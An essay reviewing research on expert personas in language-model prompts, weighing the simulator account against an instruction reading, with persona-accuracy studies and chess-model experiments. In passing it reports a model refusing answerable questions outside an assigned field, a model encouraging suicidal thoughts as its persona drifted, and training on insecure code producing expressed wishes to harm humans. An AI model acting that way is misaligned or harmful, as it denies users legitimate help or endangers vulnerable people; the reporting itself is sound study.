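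Nardo's argument fits base models best, and Shanahan and colleagues also focused on them. Post-trained models answer by default as a helpful assistant, but defenders of the simulator account say this assistant is also a simulated character. In Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, Scott Alexander argues that a model punished for simulating bad characters will start to simulate good ones, and that ChatGPT now simulates only one character, the assistant. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) extends the idea to prompts by treating a role description as a way to make the model favour suitable characters among the many it has learned.

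In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) writes that developers began with a very incomplete description of the assistant character, and that the model had to fill in the rest, partly from what people write about language models. Describing the assistant as an expert would then supply a detail that the developers left open. But in a comment on the essay, nostalgebraist doubts that anyone can deceive a model effectively in the long run, given how much text it has learned from. If so, praise that does not fit the rest of a conversation may have little effect.

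Marks and colleagues develop this into the persona selection model. A model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, when it is trained to predict text. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. One of their examples suggests that a plain description can change how the Assistant behaves. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without giving it any examples of Pangolin doing so. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German.

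This is good evidence that a statement of fact can change a model's behaviour even when it contains no instruction. It is weaker evidence about expertise, because the model could already write German and only had to learn when to do it. The researchers also taught the model the fact through training, and stating it in a prompt could have a different effect.

When Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual formatting of a conversation, it continued the line as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. The model's habit of helping therefore depended on signs that a user was talking to an assistant.

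Researchers can also record a model's internal activity as a long list of numbers and find a direction of change that goes with a trait, such as flattering the user. Pushing the activity in that direction strengthens the trait in the model's text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took such directions from early in pretraining and found that they still controlled the same traits after post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction that measures how closely a model resembles its usual assistant persona. Marks and colleagues report that the same direction exists in base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. They also report that the Assistant lies close to helpful professionals.

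Context can also move a post-trained model away from its assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* describes a conversation between Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a simulated user in emotional distress. As the conversation went on, the model's internal activity drifted away from the assistant, and it eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activity within a normal range reduced the problem. A post-trained model may therefore adjust its character to its context, as the simulator account predicts, but here the change came from a long conversation, not from a sentence describing the model.

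Selection may not be the full explanation, however. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added material about a desired AI character to the training data from the beginning. By the end of pretraining, this model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, compared with 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A clear gap appeared only after post-training had tied the character to the assistant. A base model may therefore show little of what it has learned about a character until post-training brings it out.

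### "You are an expert" as a request

One reason to think a model reads "You are an expert" as an instruction is that, in post-training, developers reinforce an assistant's replies to users when they are helpful and accurate. Someone who writes "You are an expert" in such a conversation presumably wants a certain kind of reply. The model can learn to provide one, with more technical vocabulary and more detail, without inferring anything about how able the assistant is.

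The same reasoning weakens Nardo's argument about absurd praise. A user who tells an assistant it has an IQ of 9000 is more likely trying a prompting trick than writing a novel. Even a base model might infer this if its training data is recent enough, since people have published many conversations with chatbots. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier chatbots already seems to influence the characters that current ones play.

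Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, made a related argument in a reply to nostalgebraist about whether writing about dangerous AI could make future models dangerous. He imagined a model with only two characters, one good and one bad. Writing about dangerous AI might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits (two bits is a factor of four), but post-training shifts it by many orders of magnitude more. If post-training has a similarly large effect on whether a model writes fact or fiction, a line of praise in the prompt might not matter much either.

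In the example, suppose post-training multiplies the odds that the model will continue with factual text by 1,000, from 9:1 to 9,000:1. Absurd praise, which is 100 times as common in fiction as in factual text, would reduce the odds to 90:1, so the model would still continue with factual text about 99% of the time. If post-training has also made the assistant as reliable as the praised characters, it will be right about 90% of the time with modest praise, absurd praise, or none. In the same discussion, Vivek Hebbar suspected that training does not closely resemble Bayesian updating. If so, both versions of the calculation may be poor guides to real models.

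Some of the best support for the instruction reading comes from Marks and colleagues themselves. Training a model to write code with security flaws can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, such as by expressing a desire to harm humans. But when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer has this effect. Marks and colleagues explain that a programmer who inserts flaws without being asked is probably malicious, while one who does so on request is only following instructions. They compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

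If an assistant sounds like an expert because a user asked it to, the model could not judge its ability from how it sounds. Similarly, readers cannot judge a text by its confident tone if an editor has imposed that tone on every text. A model that recognises praise in its prompt as a request to sound like an expert should therefore not conclude that its next answer will be right, even if it treats everything else in the prompt as evidence.

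*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) offers evidence that common expert personas may not change a post-trained model much. G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, using prompts of the form "You are a librarian". G. then asked the same model, without any character prompt, whether it had written them. The probability that it said it had was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries, about the same as for its own, but only 0.05 for the pirate's. The professor, the academic and the librarian were all close to the default assistant, both in these judgements and in the model's internal activity.

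The model also seemed to use the default assistant as a point of comparison while playing other characters. When G. asked the model, as a pirate or a dragon, whether it had written a text, its answer depended on how much easier the text was to predict for that character than for the default assistant. G. tried 22 other characters as the point of comparison, and none worked as well overall as the assistant. This resembles an actor who keeps a sense of self while playing a part, which fits the instruction reading. But G. interprets it as a kind of Bayesian inference, and the results are correlations. One-sentence summaries also reveal little about expertise, so the experiment doesn't show whether the professor would solve harder problems than the assistant.

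There is also direct evidence that post-trained models are not pure predictors. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a user message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. The model's preferred task was a probability question, and the other was to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. They then had the model continue the user's message from the point where the coin lands. It wrote the result that led to the probability question 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the model generally favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model usually gave both results about the same probability.

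Post-training had made the model more likely to write good news for the assistant, even when it was writing somebody else's words. An accurate predictor would have no reason to expect a coin to land in the assistant's favour. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits carry over to the other characters the model simulates. Whichever is correct, post-training can affect more than the assistant's own replies, and a theory based only on what people wrote in the training data will miss some of these effects.

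### Where the two views overlap

The simulator account can accommodate much of the instruction reading, because a model that simulates a helpful assistant will also simulate the assistant's willingness to follow instructions, including an instruction to play an expert. Marks and colleagues discuss a version of this in which one simulated character plays another. The two accounts still disagree about what changes when the model reads the praise. On the simulator account, the model revises its estimate of who is answering and how able that person is, while on the instruction reading, the assistant and its ability stay the same and only its task changes.

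A model could do both, and the mixture may shift as training methods change. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier post-training could make models less like their base models, though they did not find that their account became less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. But nostalgebraist, in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, has the impression that assistants' personalities have become less coherent as models have become more capable. If so, predictions of an assistant's behavior based on its character may become less reliable.

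### What each view predicts

The table assumes that a description of expertise is either purely evidence or purely an instruction. A real model may fall somewhere in between.

| Change | Simulator account | Instruction reading |
|---|---|---|
| Add modest praise | More right answers, if the model can do better than it does by default | An expert's style, with about as many right answers |
| Replace modest praise with absurd praise | Fewer right answers | About as many right answers, perhaps in a more theatrical style |
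| Call the writer a beginner | Beginners' mistakes | Simpler wording, with mistakes only if the user seems to want them |
| Praise the author of a text that the model is to continue, without asking for anything | Much the same effect as calling the model an expert | Little effect |
| Write "answer as an expert would" instead of "you are an expert" | Possibly a different effect, since the two phrases occur in different kinds of text | The same effect |
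| Show an earlier mistake by the expert | More mistakes afterwards | Little change |
| Use the base model | An effect in the same direction | Little effect, because the model has not learned to follow instructions |

The comparison with the base model also tests the persona accounts. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) explains that the persona selection model implies a base model should account for much of its post-trained version's behaviour, or all of it in the theory's strongest form. If an expert persona helped only after post-training, that would be evidence against the strongest form.

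The two views also differ on traits that the prompt doesn't mention. A model that infers that an expert is writing should take on other habits common among experts, including irrelevant ones, while a model that is following an instruction should change only what the instruction covers. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a test of this. The experimenter tells the model that it likes or dislikes risk, then has it choose between two sales regions with the same expected sales, and between two colours of phone case. The description should affect the choice of region, but if it also affects the choice of colour, it has changed something irrelevant. Both questions are necessary because a model that ignored the description would also choose the same colour every time.

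The prediction about modest praise is hard to test. If an expert persona changes a model's style but not its accuracy, the model may have taken the persona as an instruction, or it may have tried to imitate an expert and lacked the ability. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs questions that the model normally gets wrong but can answer correctly under some other prompt. Checking whether the model can answer correctly under another prompt also helps to explain a mistake by a praised character. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right answer. If a model gets a question right without praise and wrong with it, a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the mistake.

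## Experiments with expert personas

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have published prompting advice that includes expert personas, such as "You are a world-class Python developer." Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, tested whether sentences like this help models answer hard questions. They used 198 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a science test on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65%, and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question.

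Basil and colleagues had six models from OpenAI and Google answer every question 25 times under each prompt. Some prompts described a world-class expert in a field such as physics or law. Others described a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, or a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. The researchers reported only how often the answers were right, not how expert they sounded.

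### Accuracy on questions with known answers

On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved any model's accuracy. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 9.8 percentage points. Basil and colleagues regard this as a quirk of that model. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved modestly with all five expert personas reported for it, including by 8.9 points with the engineer persona.

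Matching the expert to the question did not help either. On GPQA Diamond, a physicist persona did no better than the baseline on physics questions. A mismatched persona could seriously hurt performance. When the prompt gave Gemini 2.5 Flash expertise in an unrelated field, it refused to answer in about 11 of 25 attempts at each question, usually explaining that it lacked the relevant expertise, although its knowledge was unchanged.

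However, the baseline also included praise, because the experiment's standard system prompt (text that comes before the user's message) described the model as "a very intelligent assistant". The comparison may therefore show the effect of adding specific expertise to general praise, rather than the effect of adding praise to a bare question.

Earlier studies disagreed about expert personas, as Hu, Rostami and Thomason recount in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026). A 2023 study reported gains from ExpertPrompting, a method in which a model writes a detailed description of a suitable expert for each question. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit.

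Hu and colleagues argue that the effect depends on the task. They tested small models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a minimal one such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the letters A to D, so there was no writing style to judge. The models also wrote no reasoning, so a persona could not have helped by making them work through a problem more carefully.

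The paper's detailed results make the harm harder to attribute to expertise. With matched experts, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy stayed at 68.3% in science and 63.6% in the humanities. All of its loss came from social science and miscellaneous questions, for which the prompt described a helpful assistant instead of an expert. (A chart in the same paper shows losses in all four groups for a model with nearly the same baseline, so the two sets of results do not agree.) Llama-3.1-8B did lose about 14 points in both science and the humanities. Its accuracy in social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had only lost access to some facts should not do worse than chance, so the prompt may have pushed it towards particular answer letters.

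*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reported more favourable results. It tested nine open-weight models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks containing 21,575 questions in total. The models answered without random sampling, and a program checked their answers against a key. Some expert personas were fixed for a whole task, such as "an expert in math". Gemma-2-27B, one of the nine models, wrote the rest to suit each question at three levels of detail, such as an expert in history, ancient history or Minoan civilisation.

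The expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best with the middle level of detail, improving on 37% of tasks and getting significantly worse on none. Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of tasks with the most detailed experts and better on half as many. Across all models, the fixed experts did not significantly improve average performance, and each extra level of detail added only 0.8 points.

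The detailed personas may also help by hinting at how to solve the problem. One of them described an expert in the properties of the ceiling function, which rounds a number up. When this description accompanies a maths problem, it indicates which idea the solution probably requires. A plain hint without the praise might work just as well.

Irrelevant details sometimes affected accuracy far more than expertise did. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, and accuracy fell by up to almost 30 points. The usual effect was smaller, since that figure comes from the worst name or colour on the worst-affected task, but names and colours also lowered accuracy on average. A difference between an expert persona and no persona may therefore come from the extra sentence rather than the expertise it describes. A fairer test would compare the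 expert persona with an equally long description that is irrelevant to the task.

### Depth, clarity and other judged qualities

Hu and colleagues also used MT-Bench, which contains 80 two-part requests in eight categories. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored the responses from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy, depth and clarity together, so a better score could reflect better content or better presentation. Long expert personas raised scores in five categories:

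| Category | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Extracting information | +0.65 |
| Science and engineering | +0.60 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 |
| Writing and role play | Higher in both |
| Mathematics | −0.10 |
| Humanities | −0.20 |
| Coding | −0.65 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to a structured format that suited the judge rather than to new facts. But Mistral-7B's scores fell in all eight categories, lowering its average from 8.74 to 7.16.

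The experiments also included two models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Almost any persona improved these models' scores on reasoning, coding and science, and a persona with matching expertise had no clear advantage over a random one. Extra text at the start of the prompt seems to have helped these models whether or not it described relevant expertise.

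A side result in the paper shows how a model judge can mistake a sign of success for success. Mistral-7B scored its own answers to maths questions, with and without a mathematician persona, and gave the persona's answer the higher score in 68 of 100 cases. But on MT-Bench, the same persona lowered its maths score from 9.05 to 6.10 according to the outside judge. One problem was to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without the persona, the model correctly answered 35/36. With it, the model added 3 and 6 and concluded that nine outcomes total less than 3, although only one does. The longer versions of the persona described someone who double-checks every calculation, but the model did not correct this error.

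*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored separately the qualities that MT-Bench combines. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles, from cardiologist to software architect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced it. For the last row of the table, a search program and a model chose a specialist to suit each question.

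| Prompt | Depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.37 |
| Chosen specialist | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.38 |

Expert roles made the answers deeper but less clear, and neither change is visible in the average score. Answers given in an expert role scored slightly higher than answers given with no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and lower on requests to explain a concept (4.32 against 4.44). They were also longer, with more caveats and technical terms. Another model scored the answers, with no human ratings or answer key, so even the accuracy scores partly measure how accurate an answer looked to that model.

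The most recent evidence comes from real user requests. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took chat logs in which users assigned the model a role, then wrote a second version of each request without the role. They gave both versions to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model judged most qualities of the answers against a checklist based on the version without a role. Three people also scored 100 pairs of answers, and they agreed with the model judge about as well as with one another.

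Assigning a role raised scores for expert depth by 8 to 20 points on six of the models and barely changed them on the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. The overall gain persisted when Ji and colleagues compared answers of similar length. The main judge also rated most models' claims about their subject as more accurate with a role. When models from other companies judged a sample of the answers, they also rated the answers with a role as deeper, but the result for accuracy reversed.

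Each request included constraints that a program could check, such as a fixed number of sentences or a ban on commas. Adding a role reduced the share of answers that met all of them by 17 to 30 percentage points on every model. Roles also led to more unsupported details, because the answers were longer. For the largest Qwen model, about a third of these details were statistics and a quarter were names of people, institutions or other entities.

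Some of the added depth was in the content, not just the tone. One user wanted a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model's answer was a generic prediction method. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the answer included a warning that aggressive fluid treatment, which is standard for sepsis, can endanger patients with brain injuries. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2, though nobody checked the medical advice.

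### Stated confidence and calibration

The clearest test of a sign of success is to ask a model how many questions it expects to get right. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen et al., 2025) did this with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, using science questions from MMLU and GPQA in groups of ten. In one prompt the model answered the questions, and in another it only estimated how many it could answer. It did both in the role of an expert, a layman and a randomly chosen person.

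All three models claimed more confidence when playing experts and less when playing laymen, while their accuracy stayed about the same. The models stated their confidence as numbers, so no judge was needed to rate it. A well-calibrated model is right about as often as its confidence implies. If a model correctly expects to get six questions in ten right, an expert persona that raises its estimate to eight makes it overconfident without making it more accurate.

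*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) compared prompts that began "You are a confident GPT" with prompts that began "You are a cautious GPT" and found almost no difference in stated confidence, accuracy or calibration. These prompts described a temperament rather than a level of knowledge. Models at the time also usually stated a confidence between 80% and 100%, which left little room to express more.

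In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had five medical language models decide whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. They measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to these options. The cases were 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or related condition and 201 people with more routine complaints. When the prompt described the model as an emergency physician or nurse, accuracy on the emergency cases rose by up to about 20 points, and calibration improved by a similar amount. On the routine cases, accuracy fell by about 10 points and calibration worsened.

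These personas also made the models choose emergency care more often. This raises accuracy where most patients need emergency care and lowers it where few do, even if a model is no better at identifying which patients need it. Calibration can also improve in a group with many emergencies, because a model that is confident about an emergency will be right more often. Describing the physician as bold or cautious did not reliably control how often the models chose emergency care. One model recommended it more often with the cautious description than with the bold one, and another did the reverse.

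Abdullahi and colleagues also compared model judges with three clinicians, who were co-authors but did not know which persona had written which response. For each task, the researchers chose 50 pairs of responses on which three model judges had agreed. The judges had preferred the medical persona in half of them. On questions about patient safety, the clinicians preferred the medical persona in 77.5% of judgements in which they had at least 50% confidence. On the reasoning behind triage decisions, they reported low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements. A medical persona can therefore appeal to professionals, but they may find it hard to say whether it reasons better.

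### Descriptions of weak performers

In the tests by Basil and colleagues, expert personas rarely raised accuracy, but low-knowledge personas often lowered it. On GPQA Diamond, o4-mini did worse as a layperson, a young child and a toddler, and GPT-4o did worse as a toddler. Personas that seemed more ignorant tended to lower accuracy more.

*Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared personas of strong and weak students. Seven models each answered 100 school maths problems three times. The prompt described a middle-school student in detail. The strong student was described as making no mistakes, while the weak one was described as struggling with arithmetic, and the prompt asked for realistic errors.

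| Model | No persona | Strong student | Weak student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 78.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7% | 78.7% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 94.0% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 97.0% | 79.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 97.7% | 74.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% |

Models that already scored 99% had almost no room to improve, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. Llama 3.1 8B had room to gain 25 points but gained three, and it lost nearly 29 with the weak student persona. When the experimenters then asked the models to revise any answer that did not fit the weak student, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell further, to 27%.

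When o1 played a weak student, it showed the signs of failure without failing, the reverse of the usual worry about expert personas. It was still right 99% of the time in that role. GPT-4o rated the contrast between each model's two students from 1 to 3 and gave o1 an average of 2.7. Its ratings correlated well with human ones (0.77). As the weak student, o1 often made an arithmetic mistake and then corrected it. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that o1 had learned in training to fix its own errors, so it corrected the mistakes that the prompt called for.

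Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found a similar result with real exam questions in medicine, English and mathematics. They tested more than 20 models, some of them with prompts describing students of low, average or high ability. Questions that were hard for human students were often easy for the models, which remained capable even when prompted to act as weak students. Lowering a model's accuracy is therefore easier than raising it, but a description alone may not lower it to a real person's level.

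Lowering a model's accuracy is easier than raising it. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, so it would average 70 correct. If describing it as ignorant leads it to guess on every question, its average falls to 25. Describing it as an expert can raise the score only if it could work out some of the other 40 answers but normally doesn't.

The harm from low-knowledge characters shows that a persona can change which answer a model gives, not only how it words the answer. This does not imply that the opposite description should help. Some of these prompts also come close to being requests for mistakes, such as the one that mentions a toddler's belief about the moon. The layperson prompt is more informative because o4-mini became less accurate even though the persona was described only as lacking special training.

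### Why experts rarely raise accuracy

Expert personas may fail to help because they supply only signs of success. The experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this explanation best, since confidence changed but accuracy did not. The maths answers that Mistral-7B overrated also fit. But the explanation cannot account for every result. In the sepsis example, the answer given with the persona mentioned a relevant danger that the original answer had left out, and human scorers largely agreed with the model judge about expert depth.

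Another explanation is that, after post-training, models already answer factual questions as well as they can. A strong-student persona would then score about the same as no persona, as it did in the experiment by Senthil Kumar and colleagues. A persona could still improve answers to open-ended requests, because a short default answer may omit much of what the model could include, and a role can indicate which parts the user wants.

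The gains by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.1-70B suggest that some models did have room to improve on factual questions. Basil and colleagues also report that personas could dramatically raise or lower accuracy on individual questions. If these changes are not due to chance, models sometimes fail at questions they could answer under another prompt. An experimenter could check this by choosing the best prompt for each question in one set of runs and then testing it in a fresh set. Without the second set, the experimenter could mistake lucky runs for hidden ability.

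A model might instead take the persona as an instruction about style. This would explain why o1 wrote like a weak student while giving right answers, and why the answers in Ji and colleagues' study became more specialised while breaking other instructions. An expert role may conflict with a length limit if experts usually write at length. Hu and colleagues also report that models trained more to follow system prompts reacted more strongly to personas. These models lost more accuracy on MMLU, but they also refused more harmful requests when the persona was a safety monitor.

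Some personas changed decisions as well as style. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused questions outside its assigned field, and the emergency physician personas sent more patients to hospital. An instruction to play a role can cover what the character knows and decides as well as how it writes.

The lack of room to improve probably explains most of the absence of gains on multiple-choice questions, since even the more favourable results show only small average gains. It does not explain why the model states higher confidence when given an expert persona. For that to happen, the model must also be copying how experts talk about their ability without checking its own.

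### Post-trained models and the simulator account

All of these experiments used post-trained models, so they test the simulator account only indirectly. The account predicts an improvement when a prompt moves the model from a less capable character to a more capable one. But the default assistant already resembles a helpful professional, and in G.'s experiment the professor and the academic were close to it. If the model was already simulating someone who answers almost as well as an expert, the account also predicts little improvement. It predicts more change from a toddler persona, which is much further from the assistant.

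The experiments could also miss a small improvement. Basil and colleagues report intervals that extend about six points on either side of the two significant gains described above. If the default assistant were right 70% of the time and the expert 72%, a test with this precision would usually find no significant difference. The simulator account would then be right about the direction of the effect, but the effect would be of little use to anyone writing a prompt.

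These studies also did not test how much praise is too much. Hu and colleagues found that longer personas did more harm on MMLU, but this does not clearly support Nardo's warning about excessive praise, because the longer descriptions were not absurd and also put more unrelated text before the question.

A more direct test would vary the writer's stated ability in prompts for a base model, which has no default assistant persona that already tries to answer correctly. Chess models trained only to predict moves in game records come closer to this test, because the records can state each player's strength.

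## Chess records that state the players' strength and the result

Databases usually store chess games as text in Portable Game Notation. *ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a record as a header, which can include the players' names, their ratings and the final result, followed by the moves. A model that continues such a record has therefore read about the players, and often the result, before it writes any moves. A high rating works much like an expert persona, and the stated result is an outcome stipulation.

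Chess also makes success easy to measure. An experimenter can count a model's wins or grade its moves with a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person. The engine grades only the moves, so technical vocabulary or a confident tone cannot raise the score, as it can with the model judges in some persona experiments.

Players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number calculated from their results. Beginners have ratings of about 500 and the best professionals come close to 3000. If A has the rating R_A and B has the rating R_B, A's expected score is

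E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player should score 76% against someone rated 200 points lower and 91% against someone rated 400 points lower. Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate a model's rating from its score. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, puts the margin of error at about 70 points either way after 100 games. Websites and engines use slightly different scales, so the same rating may mean different things in different studies.

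The formula for conditioning gives a rough idea of how much a stated result could change a model's moves. White won 49.1% of the 1.07 billion online games that Badanin collected. Suppose a model conditions exactly on a White win, in a position where White has that average chance of winning. A White move that cuts the chance to 10% becomes about a fifth as common as it would be without the stated result (0.10 / 0.491), while a move that guarantees a win becomes only about twice as common (1 / 0.491). If the model is playing Black, the same stated result makes its mistakes more common, because it is conditioning on its own loss.

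### GPT-3.5 as a world champion

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions, so it was not a base model. Users soon discovered that it could play chess. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) had it play 439 games against the engine Stockfish, which he weakened to levels estimated at 1300 to 2000 Elo.

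Acher's main header described a world championship game between Magnus Carlsen, rated 2885, and Ian Nepomniachtchi, rated 2812. Another described a tournament game in Rennes between players rated 2737 and 2612, whose names were made by combining the names of real grandmasters. At temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, the model played at about 1742 Elo with the championship header and 1752 with the Rennes header. Acher concluded that no special header made the model play much better.

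However, both headers described very strong players and a White win, so the experiment did not test the effect of omitting that description. It showed only that replacing one strong pair of players with another made little difference. Acher played 99 games with the Rennes header, so the test could also have missed a difference of several dozen points.

Neither header made the model play anywhere near the stated strength. A player rated 1750 would expect to score about 1.5 points in 1,000 games against one rated 2885. Even if the model inferred that Carlsen was playing, its own ability limited how well it could imitate him.

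GPT-4, given an expert persona in a chat, played worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Acher told it that it was a "professional, top international grand-master chess player". It played at about 1305 Elo and wrote an illegal move in 32% of its games against Stockfish, compared with 16% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Acher had first given GPT-4 the game headers without the persona, but it tended to reply with explanations or with moves that his program could not read. He reports no rating for those attempts, so the effect of the persona is unknown. He attributed GPT-4's weak play mainly to its training for chat.

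### The games that ended "1-0"

In 49 of the 439 games, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct wrote "1-0", the notation for a White win, instead of a move. It was playing Black in all but one of them. Acher analysed 48 of these games with Stockfish and found that White could force checkmate in 19 and had a large advantage in another 25, while the remaining four were unclear.

The output could be read as a resignation. Strong players usually resign hopeless games, and when Black resigns, the game record ends with "1-0" after White's last move. Acher doubts that the model resigned on purpose, and regards the output as an accident of text completion that still reflected an accurate assessment of the position.

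The model may instead have been repeating the result stated in the header. Acher's post shows only headers with a White win, so it is unclear whether his program changed the result when the model played Black. If the header still contained "1-0", the outputs fit both this explanation and resignation. If it contained "0-1", the outputs contradicted the header 48 times, which would strongly favour resignation.

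The model also lost games as White, yet "0-1" does not appear among the illegal outputs that Acher lists. A header that gave the result as a White win would explain this difference between the colours, as the rival explanation holds, but so would the format of the prompts. When the model played White, the prompt ended with the number of the next move, such as "31.", and game records do not put a result there. When it played Black, the prompt ended with White's move, which a result can follow.

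Stockfish's analysis does rule out the simplest version of the rival explanation, because a model that copied the header regardless of the position would also have written "1-0" in many level games. There is also independent evidence that models can learn when people resign. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model called Allie on human games, with resignation as one of the available moves. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player had resigned and in 0.1% of the others.

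So the model had probably learned when Black tends to resign, and a header that gave White the win may have made it more likely to end the game. An experimenter could test this by having the model play Black from the same lost positions with "1-0", "0-1" or no result in the header. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) later used the championship header but always stated a win for the model's own side, so it did not make this comparison either.

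If Acher's header stayed the same, his games offer a rough test of whether a stated defeat weakens play. The model's rating was 1715 as White and 1671 as Black, a small gap that White's advantage of moving first could explain. Without the games with illegal moves, the ratings were 1725 as White and 1809 as Black, but this leaves out dozens of games that the model was losing as Black, so the 1809 exaggerates its strength.

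### What the moves reveal about the players

The moves in a chess record, like its header, are evidence about who is playing. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave the same model a header for a drawn game between Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Carlsen, rated 2800. The game began with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king on the second move. A player trying to win would have developed a piece, but the model moved Black's king too.

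The model played a terrible move despite the ratings stated in the header, but those ratings may not have made the move much less likely. Strong players do play this way when they are joking, so the model's reply was a good prediction of that behavior. Carlini notes that Carlsen and another leading grandmaster, Hikaru Nakamura, once played this opening against each other.

Carlini then tested the model on chess puzzles, which ask for the best sequence of moves in a given position. The model needed the moves that led to that position, so Carlini supplied them from the original game. In a second version, a program generated a different history that reached the same position through legal but absurd moves, with players giving away their queens for no reason. The model solved only about half as many puzzles with the absurd histories.

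Carlini suggests that the model may have inferred from the strange moves that the players were weak. A few moves can outweigh a header. For example, if a header makes the odds 99 to 1 that the players are strong, and weak players make a certain kind of mistake 20 times as often as strong ones, then one such mistake lowers the odds to about 5 to 1, and a second makes them about 4 to 1 that the players are weak. Carlini also suggests that the absurd histories may instead have made the model lose track of where the pieces were.

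*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) provides evidence for the first explanation from much smaller models, trained to predict the next character in 16 million games from the chess website Lichess. The training text contained the moves but no ratings. A simple classifier using the larger model's internal activity could still distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained model. The trained model had learned to estimate skill because this helps predict the next move.

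Karvonen next averaged the model's activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this skill vector to the model's activity should make the model continue a game as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The table shows how the larger model scored against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300.

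| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

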